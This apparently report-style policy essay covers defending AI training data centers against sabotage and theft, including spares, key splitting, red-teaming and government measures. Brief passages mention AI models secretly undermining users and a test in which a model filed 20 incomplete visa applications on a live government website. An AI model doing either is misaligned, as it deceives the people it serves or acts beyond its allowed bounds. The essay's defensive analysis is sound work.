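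Spare equipment can be worth buying even if the owner will probably never use it. At a one-gigawatt site, an idle day wastes about $14 million of computing equipment, by the estimate in the first section. Suppose the loss of one large unit idles a tenth of the chips, and a stored replacement shortens the outage from nine months to one. The replacement would save about $340 million. Even if the chance of such a loss is only 1 percent a year, the owner could justify spending $3.4 million a year on keeping a replacement. The owner has to store it well away from the original, or the same fire could destroy both.

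It is cheaper to plan for all this before construction. IAPS points out that some security features are impossible to add later, and that operators are building data centers at an unprecedented rate. The owner of a running site can still add guards and cameras, but can hardly move two power supplies farther apart or build a wall between two cooling plants without a long shutdown.

A laboratory can test these protections by hiring people who know how states carry out such operations. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society which security projects would bring the most benefit for their cost. Standards for red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, came second, and plans for responding to incidents came third. The ranking is a small opinion poll, and three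 of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND showed the disclosure to independent reviewers. The recommendation still makes sense, because people who designed a site can easily overlook its weaknesses.

AI companies also use the word red-teaming for testing a model's safeguards against misuse. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human attempts in all 24 comparisons. Those tests tried to get around the filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons, so they don't show how well the company could protect a data center.

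Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that an intruder had altered or replaced the model. While building it, the company began signing all the text that passes between its internal systems, and this has revealed one rare, harmless error. However, if someone corrupts a model during training, the check will not detect it, because the finished weights it checks against are already corrupt.

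A laboratory needs to practice recovering from an attack. Meta's test, in which engineers shut down one replica and watched the others continue, is a good start, but an attack could do much more damage. A more realistic exercise would remove several replicas and the main storage system at once, and forbid the team to use the newest checkpoint because it might be corrupt. The team would learn whether older checkpoints work, who has the keys to them, and how long it takes to prove that one is uncorrupted.

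### When protection against sabotage helps a thief

Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting into any one storage site, and that getting in lets them copy or destroy the checkpoint stored there. With one site, the chance of losing the checkpoint and the chance of having it stolen are both 5 percent. With copies at three independent sites, the chance of losing all of them falls to about one in 8,000, but the chance that a thief gets into at least one rises to 14 percent. If one administrator's account opens all three sites, the extra copies give little protection against loss, and the developer still has more places to guard.

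Encryption helps, because a stolen copy is useless without the key. But then a saboteur can make every copy useless by destroying the key. The usual compromise is to split the key into $n$ shares, any $k$ of which can restore it:

$$\text{shares a thief needs} = k, \qquad \text{shares a saboteur must destroy} = n-k+1$$

If any three of five shares restore the key, a thief must obtain three and a saboteur must destroy three. If the developer requires all five, a thief must obtain all five, but losing a single share makes every checkpoint unreadable. With $n$ shares, the two numbers always add up to $n+1$, so better protection against one attacker means worse protection against the other. The developer can add shares, but then more people hold one and restoring a checkpoint takes longer. Encrypting stored copies doesn't protect the weights while the chips are using them.

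If only a few employees understand the whole training system, a spy has fewer people to recruit, but fewer people can repair the system after an attack. Thiergart warned in 2025 that dividing up information as strictly as government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity far too much. To detect theft and sabotage, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI systems to search them. These records would also help investigators reconstruct an attack, but anyone who stole them would have an excellent guide to the company's methods.

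Most of the entries in this table are rough judgments rather than measurements:

| Measure | Effect on sabotage | Effect on theft | Effect on speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare servers and replicas | Shorten small outages, but don't help if a common cause stops them all | Little | Fewer and shorter stops | Low for spares |
| Old checkpoints stored elsewhere | Limit the loss after a fire or a corrupted run | More copies to guard | Little | Low |
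| More training sites | One attack can't stop everything | More staff, entrances and network links | Slower if the sites train one model together | Very high |
| Isolated network and signed code | Harder to alter a run, but slower to fix one | Strong protection for weights | Slower research | High |
| Separate power and cooling controls | Harder to disable a site remotely | Small benefit | Little | Moderate, and lower if planned early |
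| Stored replacement equipment | Shortens the longest outages | None | None | High, but small next to a long outage |
| An extra replica that repeats calculations | Reveals faulty hardware, but not altered code or data | Little | Slightly slower | About 8% more hardware |
| Central records of AI development | Help find the cause and the culprit | Help catch thieves, but are worth stealing | Little | Moderate |
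| Less shared knowledge among staff | Fewer people can do harm, and fewer can repair it | Protects secrets | Much slower | Mostly lost productivity |

Separate controls, stored equipment and recovery exercises improve protection against sabotage without making theft much easier, so a laboratory can start with those. Extra copies of the model are harder to judge, because each one also has to be guarded. I think a developer with a single well-protected site should still keep at least one encrypted checkpoint elsewhere, because losing months of training to a fire seems worse than guarding one more copy. Running the whole model at a second site carries a much greater risk of theft, because the weights have to be readable there.

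### What Anthropic has committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI systems that can automate research, it recommends security at roughly SL4, one level below what Thiergart and colleagues consider necessary. Anthropic says it can't commit to this on its own because competitors with weaker protection could pull ahead. It describes even its own published security plans as goals rather than firm commitments.

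The policy covers attackers who modify the weights as well as those who steal them, and says a developer should be able to guard against malicious insiders up to and including its chief executive. In its policy proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) likewise counts both theft and malicious modification of weights as critical safety incidents. This covers more than the security measures it introduced in 2025, which it designed to protect weights from non-state attackers.

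Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each new model, and in February 2026 it added regular Risk Reports about its models as a whole. In the Risk Reports, "sabotage" mostly means the possibility that an AI model secretly undermines the people using it. Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophic sabotage of this kind very low but not negligible, an assessment that has no bearing on whether someone could cut off a site's cooling.

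Anthropic's security roadmap covers outside attackers, since it defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of models. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical data center security to its goals because it is building more sites of its own. But none of its headline goals sets a deadline for restoring a disabled site. That is understandable in a policy about catastrophic risks, because a model can't cause harm while its data center is offline. Still, Anthropic has promised the public much more about keeping attackers from getting its models than about how quickly it could resume work after an attack.

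## What can governments do?

A company has strong commercial reasons to protect a training site, but a breach also harms national security and the company's competitors. IAPS expects AI companies to spend too little on security because that harm falls on others.

### Why companies may protect too little

Suppose a security measure costs $c$ a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious breach by $\Delta p$. A breach costs the company $L_1$ and everyone else $L_2$. The measure is worth buying

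$$\text{for the company if } \Delta p\,L_1 > c, \qquad \text{for society if } \Delta p\,(L_1+L_2) > c$$

In a hypothetical example, a security measure costs $20 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a breach by one percentage point. A breach would cost the company $1 billion and others $4 billion. The measure would therefore prevent an average of $50 million in losses a year, but the company declines it because only $10 million of those losses would be its own.

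Companies probably underspend more on preventing theft than on preventing sabotage. An idle one-gigawatt site costs its owner about $14 million a day, which gives the owner a strong reason to protect it. After a theft, the developer still has its model, and much of the harm falls on competitors and on the country. Competition makes companies even more reluctant to spend on security, which is why Anthropic says it can't commit alone to the level of security it recommends. But nobody has measured how much companies underspend, and IAPS concedes that foreign hackers often break into high-security government systems too.

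AI companies can't buy all the protection they need. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that a company's defenses stop at its own perimeter, but its power and communications come from outside. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) gives an example of the danger. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, in order to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. At one small utility in Massachusetts, they went unnoticed for ten months. An AI company can't inspect a utility's network or order the utility to improve its security.

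### A security standard for AI data centers

IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for its 2025 report, which makes four recommendations:

1. Write a security standard specifically for AI data centers, starting with current good practice and adding stricter levels until it covers attacks by capable states.
2. Pay for research that companies neglect, such as protecting AI chips against side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.
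3. Have companies and governments share information about attacks and near misses.
4. Find out which data center components come from China, and move their production to more trusted countries.

The standard matters most because the government could use it in several ways without a new law. It could buy AI services only from sites that meet the standard, or make meeting it a condition for exporting chips. Insurers and investors could also use it to tell well-protected sites from badly protected ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun this work. Its 2026 draft analysis describes the special risks of these sites, but doesn't set a standard that auditors could check them against.

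In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, Lee (2025) proposes a framework that covers chips, networks, physical access and geopolitics. She wants governments to give operators incentives to meet it. This leaves open who pays, and incentives may not be enough to get operators to adopt measures that mainly benefit others.

IAPS wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to help write the standard, and ARI wants intelligence agencies to assess the threats to AI companies and share what they can. Agencies that break into foreign networks know which defenses work, so they could also review designs and test finished sites. However, an agency may prefer to keep a flaw secret because it exploits the same flaw abroad. Laboratories would also give a government agency a detailed view of their most valuable systems.

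### Would critical infrastructure status help?

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The government sorts it into 16 sectors, each with a federal agency in charge. The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become a seventeenth sector, and suggests using the threshold in a 2025 executive order, which covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. ARI's proposal is broader and includes the models, the chip industry and the services that deliver AI to users. Both want CISA to be the agency in charge.

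Companies in a recognized critical infrastructure sector get practical help, often free, such as incident response, security software and threat intelligence (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Designating AI as a sector would also make one agency responsible when something new goes wrong. According to the American Security Project, AI data centers now fall under several sectors with different agencies, and no federal rule requires background checks for their staff. Lee says a 2024 presidential memorandum already designated data centers as critical. Both accounts can be true if the memorandum covers data centers through other sectors without giving them their own.

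The government has turned down similar requests before, adding neither space systems nor the bioeconomy in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. ARI replies that no existing regulator covers AI's risks, and that threats such as poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel elsewhere. This argument is convincing for the models but less so for the buildings, since fires, power cuts and drones threaten other industries too.

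The legal definition also fits training poorly. If a training run stops for a month, a new model arrives late, but hospitals and banks can keep using the old one. They would suffer much more if the sites that run finished models went down, so a sector agency with limited staff would have good reason to put those sites first. ARI and the American Security Project base much of their case on how widely the government and other industries already use AI, which supports protecting those sites more than training.

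Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to be covered eventually, in a new sector or an existing one. He also predicted that federal agencies would fight over which of them leads. IAPS makes a narrower suggestion, that the Department of Homeland Security include AI data centers in its coming rule on reporting cyber incidents.

### Sharing what companies know

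A company that reports an attack helps its competitors prepare, but risks lawsuits and bad publicity. IAPS wants the government to offer declassified intelligence in return for reports, and to require them from companies that sell to it.

Shared records could also expose sabotage that no single company would notice. In the earlier example of a saboteur who adds 10 percent to a cluster's failures, a single operator needed about 30 days of records to rule out chance. With $k$ similar clusters under the same attack and a common record of their failures, that time falls to

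$$\frac{30}{k}\ \text{days}$$

so five clusters would need only six. A faulty software update used by all five could produce the same pattern, so investigators would still have to find the cause. Companies may also hesitate to reveal how unreliable their clusters are, which is a reason to let a neutral body hold the data.

### Reserves and trusted equipment

Large electrical equipment can take years to arrive, and a government can shorten the wait in ways a company can't. The Defense Production Act lets the US government move urgent orders to the front of the queue and pay for new factories. H.R. 5927, a bill that the American Security Project mentions, would extend powers under the act to designated AI infrastructure.

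A shared reserve of spares would be cheaper than keeping one at every site. Suppose 50 sites each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing a large unit. If the losses are independent, three spares would be enough in all but about one year in 600. But the sites would have to use interchangeable units, and much of this equipment is made to order. An attack on several sites could also exhaust the reserve in a day, so a reserve for wartime would have to be much larger.

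Replacing suspect suppliers can slow repairs. In August 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14421, which lets the Department of Energy block or restrict foreign-made grid equipment linked to certain foreign entities. The National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) explains that the order also covers software, maintenance and remote access, and that the department can impose conditions on equipment already in use. This could keep tampered equipment out of the grid. But the United States imports most of its power transformers, so a broad ban would lengthen the wait for replacements unless other suppliers could meet the demand. The order doesn't ban all foreign equipment, and in September the department was still asking companies how to define what the order covers.

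### Drones and sites abroad

Fences don't stop drones, and in the United States a company that shoots one down risks prosecution, because federal law treats a drone as an aircraft. Air defense therefore falls mostly to governments. It also works less well than its success rate suggests. If the defense stops each drone with probability $p$, it stops all $n$ of them with probability

$$p^n$$

If air defenses stop each drone 90 percent of the time, a site has a 35 percent chance of escaping ten drones unharmed, and a 12 percent chance with twenty. Even when some drones get through, defenses reduce the number of hits, which can make repairs much shorter. But a country at war also needs air defenses for its cities, power plants and troops, and few governments would put a training cluster ahead of those. Inside the United States, the American Security Project expects physical attackers to be Americans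 more often than foreign agents, so policing and staff checks look more useful there.

It is unclear who has to defend American sites abroad. Three months after the first Gulf strikes, the American Security Project found no legal framework defining what the US government owes privately owned American sites in other countries, or who is liable when an attack shuts one down. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for high-security data center standards for military and intelligence work, but they hadn't appeared by June 2026. Host countries have to make their own plans, as the Emirates are doing for the Abu Dhabi campus.

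Washington could use export licenses to set conditions for AI clusters abroad, as IAPS suggests. Strict conditions would keep some clusters out of range of an enemy's drones, but they might also push host countries toward Chinese suppliers. The American Security Project already considers that shift a risk if American-linked sites keep becoming targets.

### What was in force by the end of 2026

US measures focused on cyber incidents and the behavior of AI models. In October, the White House's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, traces this to a test in which an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. NIST, the NSA and CISA then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. In November,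 the task force was still working on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving AI's supporting infrastructure, but that guidance is not a rule on how long a site may stay down.

The US government and companies currently share information about attacks with each other. Under a June executive order, the White House (2026) set up the GOLD EAGLE program to send companies and agencies warnings about software flaws, along with ways to fix them. A 2015 law protects companies that share threat information with each other and with the government. It lapsed in September 2025 and Congress revived it temporarily, but CNA reported in November 2026 that it would expire again in December. A 2022 law requires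 operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but as of June 2026 the rule to implement it was still pending.

The Department of Energy runs Project Armor, a five-year program to strengthen important energy sites against cyber and physical attacks. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) adds that several bills on grid security were still pending in Congress in November. Project Armor may do more to protect a training site's power supply than a rule about the site itself.

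The US government's own data centers have had separate rules since 2023, but *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that the law behind them was about to lapse. In August, according to CNews, the White House removed data centers from its list of critical technologies, which agencies consult when they award funding, screen foreign investment and set export controls. Under the accompanying strategy, public money should complement private investment rather than compete with it. The list is separate from the critical infrastructure sectors, so data centers lost no legal protection, but the change suggests that companies shouldn't expect Washington to pay for their security.

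The European Union has a more direct requirement. Since August 2025, its AI Act has made developers of the most capable general-purpose models provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A separate directive on network security, NIS2, requires commercial data center operators to manage their risks and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. It exempts data centers that a company runs only for itself, so it might not cover a developer's own training site. Neither law provides air defense or spare equipment.

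Britain declared data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which promised them government help in an emergency but imposed no new security duties. In November 2025, the government introduced a bill that set out such duties for data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Any frontier training cluster would far exceed both thresholds.

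### Cost, delay and secrecy

The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs an extra $2 billion for the cyber and physical defense of AI data centers by 2030. This looks far too low, since it is about 5 percent of the estimated cost of the New Carlisle site alone, and its source is a general guide to data center prices. A serious program would have to start with an estimate based on real designs.

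Delaying a project can cost as much as protecting it. If a security review held up a one-gigawatt site for a month after the chips had arrived, leaving the equipment idle would waste about $420 million. The same review during the design phase might cause no delay, because many projects are waiting for power anyway. 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, according to the American Security Project. Rules set early and kept the same for several years would therefore do much less harm than rules that change during construction.

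Secrecy is harder to limit. People who live near a data center want to know how much water and power it uses and what tax breaks it gets, and many governments already tell them little. CNews reports that only 11 of 36 US states publish what they spend to support data centers, and those 11 omit some figures. Security concerns give officials another reason to withhold this information. A 2002 law already exempts information that companies voluntarily submit about protected critical infrastructure from public records requests.

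A government can reduce this problem by publishing the security standard, which sites pass or fail it, and how much water and power the sites need, while keeping floor plans and test results secret. Naming the sites that fail would help attackers choose targets, so officials might have to wait to name a site until its owner has fixed the fault.

### Would an agreement protect sites better?

Hardening a site can also alarm a rival. A state that moves its clusters underground and surrounds them with air defenses may only want to keep its services running, but it looks much like a state preparing to race for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja share this worry, because MAIM depends on sites staying vulnerable to rivals. Other protections, such as background checks, signed software and spare equipment in a warehouse, are much less provocative, and a rival also benefits if terrorists can't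 steal a dangerous model.

Some people would prefer that states agree not to attack AI sites, or agree to limit which ones they build. The first idea has a precedent. In 1988, India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites covered, despite several armed clashes. AI sites would be easy to list, since the large ones are visible in satellite images.

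The comparison is weaker in other ways. A strike on a reactor could spread radiation across the border, so both countries had a reason to avoid one, whoever owned the plant. AI data centers may also do military work. ARI reports that the US military used AI for targeting in its operations in Iran, and Iranian state media said the strikes on Amazon's sites were meant to find out whether those sites supported American military and intelligence activities. Few states would promise to spare computers that help an enemy choose targets. An agreement might have to require separate sites for civilian and military work, and someone would have to inspect them.

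A ban on cyberattacks would be even harder to enforce than one on drone strikes, because the victim may mistake sabotage for a hardware fault. In 2015, UN members endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure by digital means. The Chinese hackers in American utilities may not have broken the norm, since they gained access without causing damage, but it evidently didn't stop them from preparing to cause it. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would at least make clear that the US government considers the norm to apply to AI.

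If states banned attacks without limiting construction, they would remove the threat that MAIM relies on but do nothing about the race. Limits on construction would address the race, but inspectors who count chips would not detect improvements in algorithms. Supporters of hardening can also argue that negotiations take years, and that no treaty would bind criminals, insiders or a government that has already decided on war. Protection against theft and accidents is therefore worth having with or without an agreement.

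### What the choice depends on

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a shift in US policy that helps to sort these proposals. The government first tried to list and protect individual assets, but its surveys were often inconsistent. It later put more weight on keeping whole systems working when one part fails. For AI, these approaches lead to different budgets, and a government that mainly wants stability between states would choose differently again:

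| Aim | Most useful measures | Measures that help less or do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Protect one training run | Security standard, staff checks, tests by intelligence agencies, air defense in wartime | A national equipment reserve, which doesn't prevent corruption or theft |
| Keep the nation's computing capacity | Chip supply, spare electrical equipment, a reliable grid, many separate sites | Costly defenses at one site, because an attacker can choose another |
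| Keep relations between states stable | Limits on attacks and construction, inspections, direct contact during an incident | Secret or heavily fortified sites, if rivals read them as preparation for a race |

Resilience has an uncertain effect on stability. Frelinger and Mueller expect it to reduce the need for threats, since a country that can absorb an attack has less reason to fear one or to strike first. But by the logic of MAIM, resilience would make sabotage pointless, and a rival would have to either accept defeat or use much greater force. A government should take this risk of escalation seriously if it believes a sudden leap to superintelligence is likely. It has much less to lose by making its sites resilient if it expects slow progress that rivals can follow.
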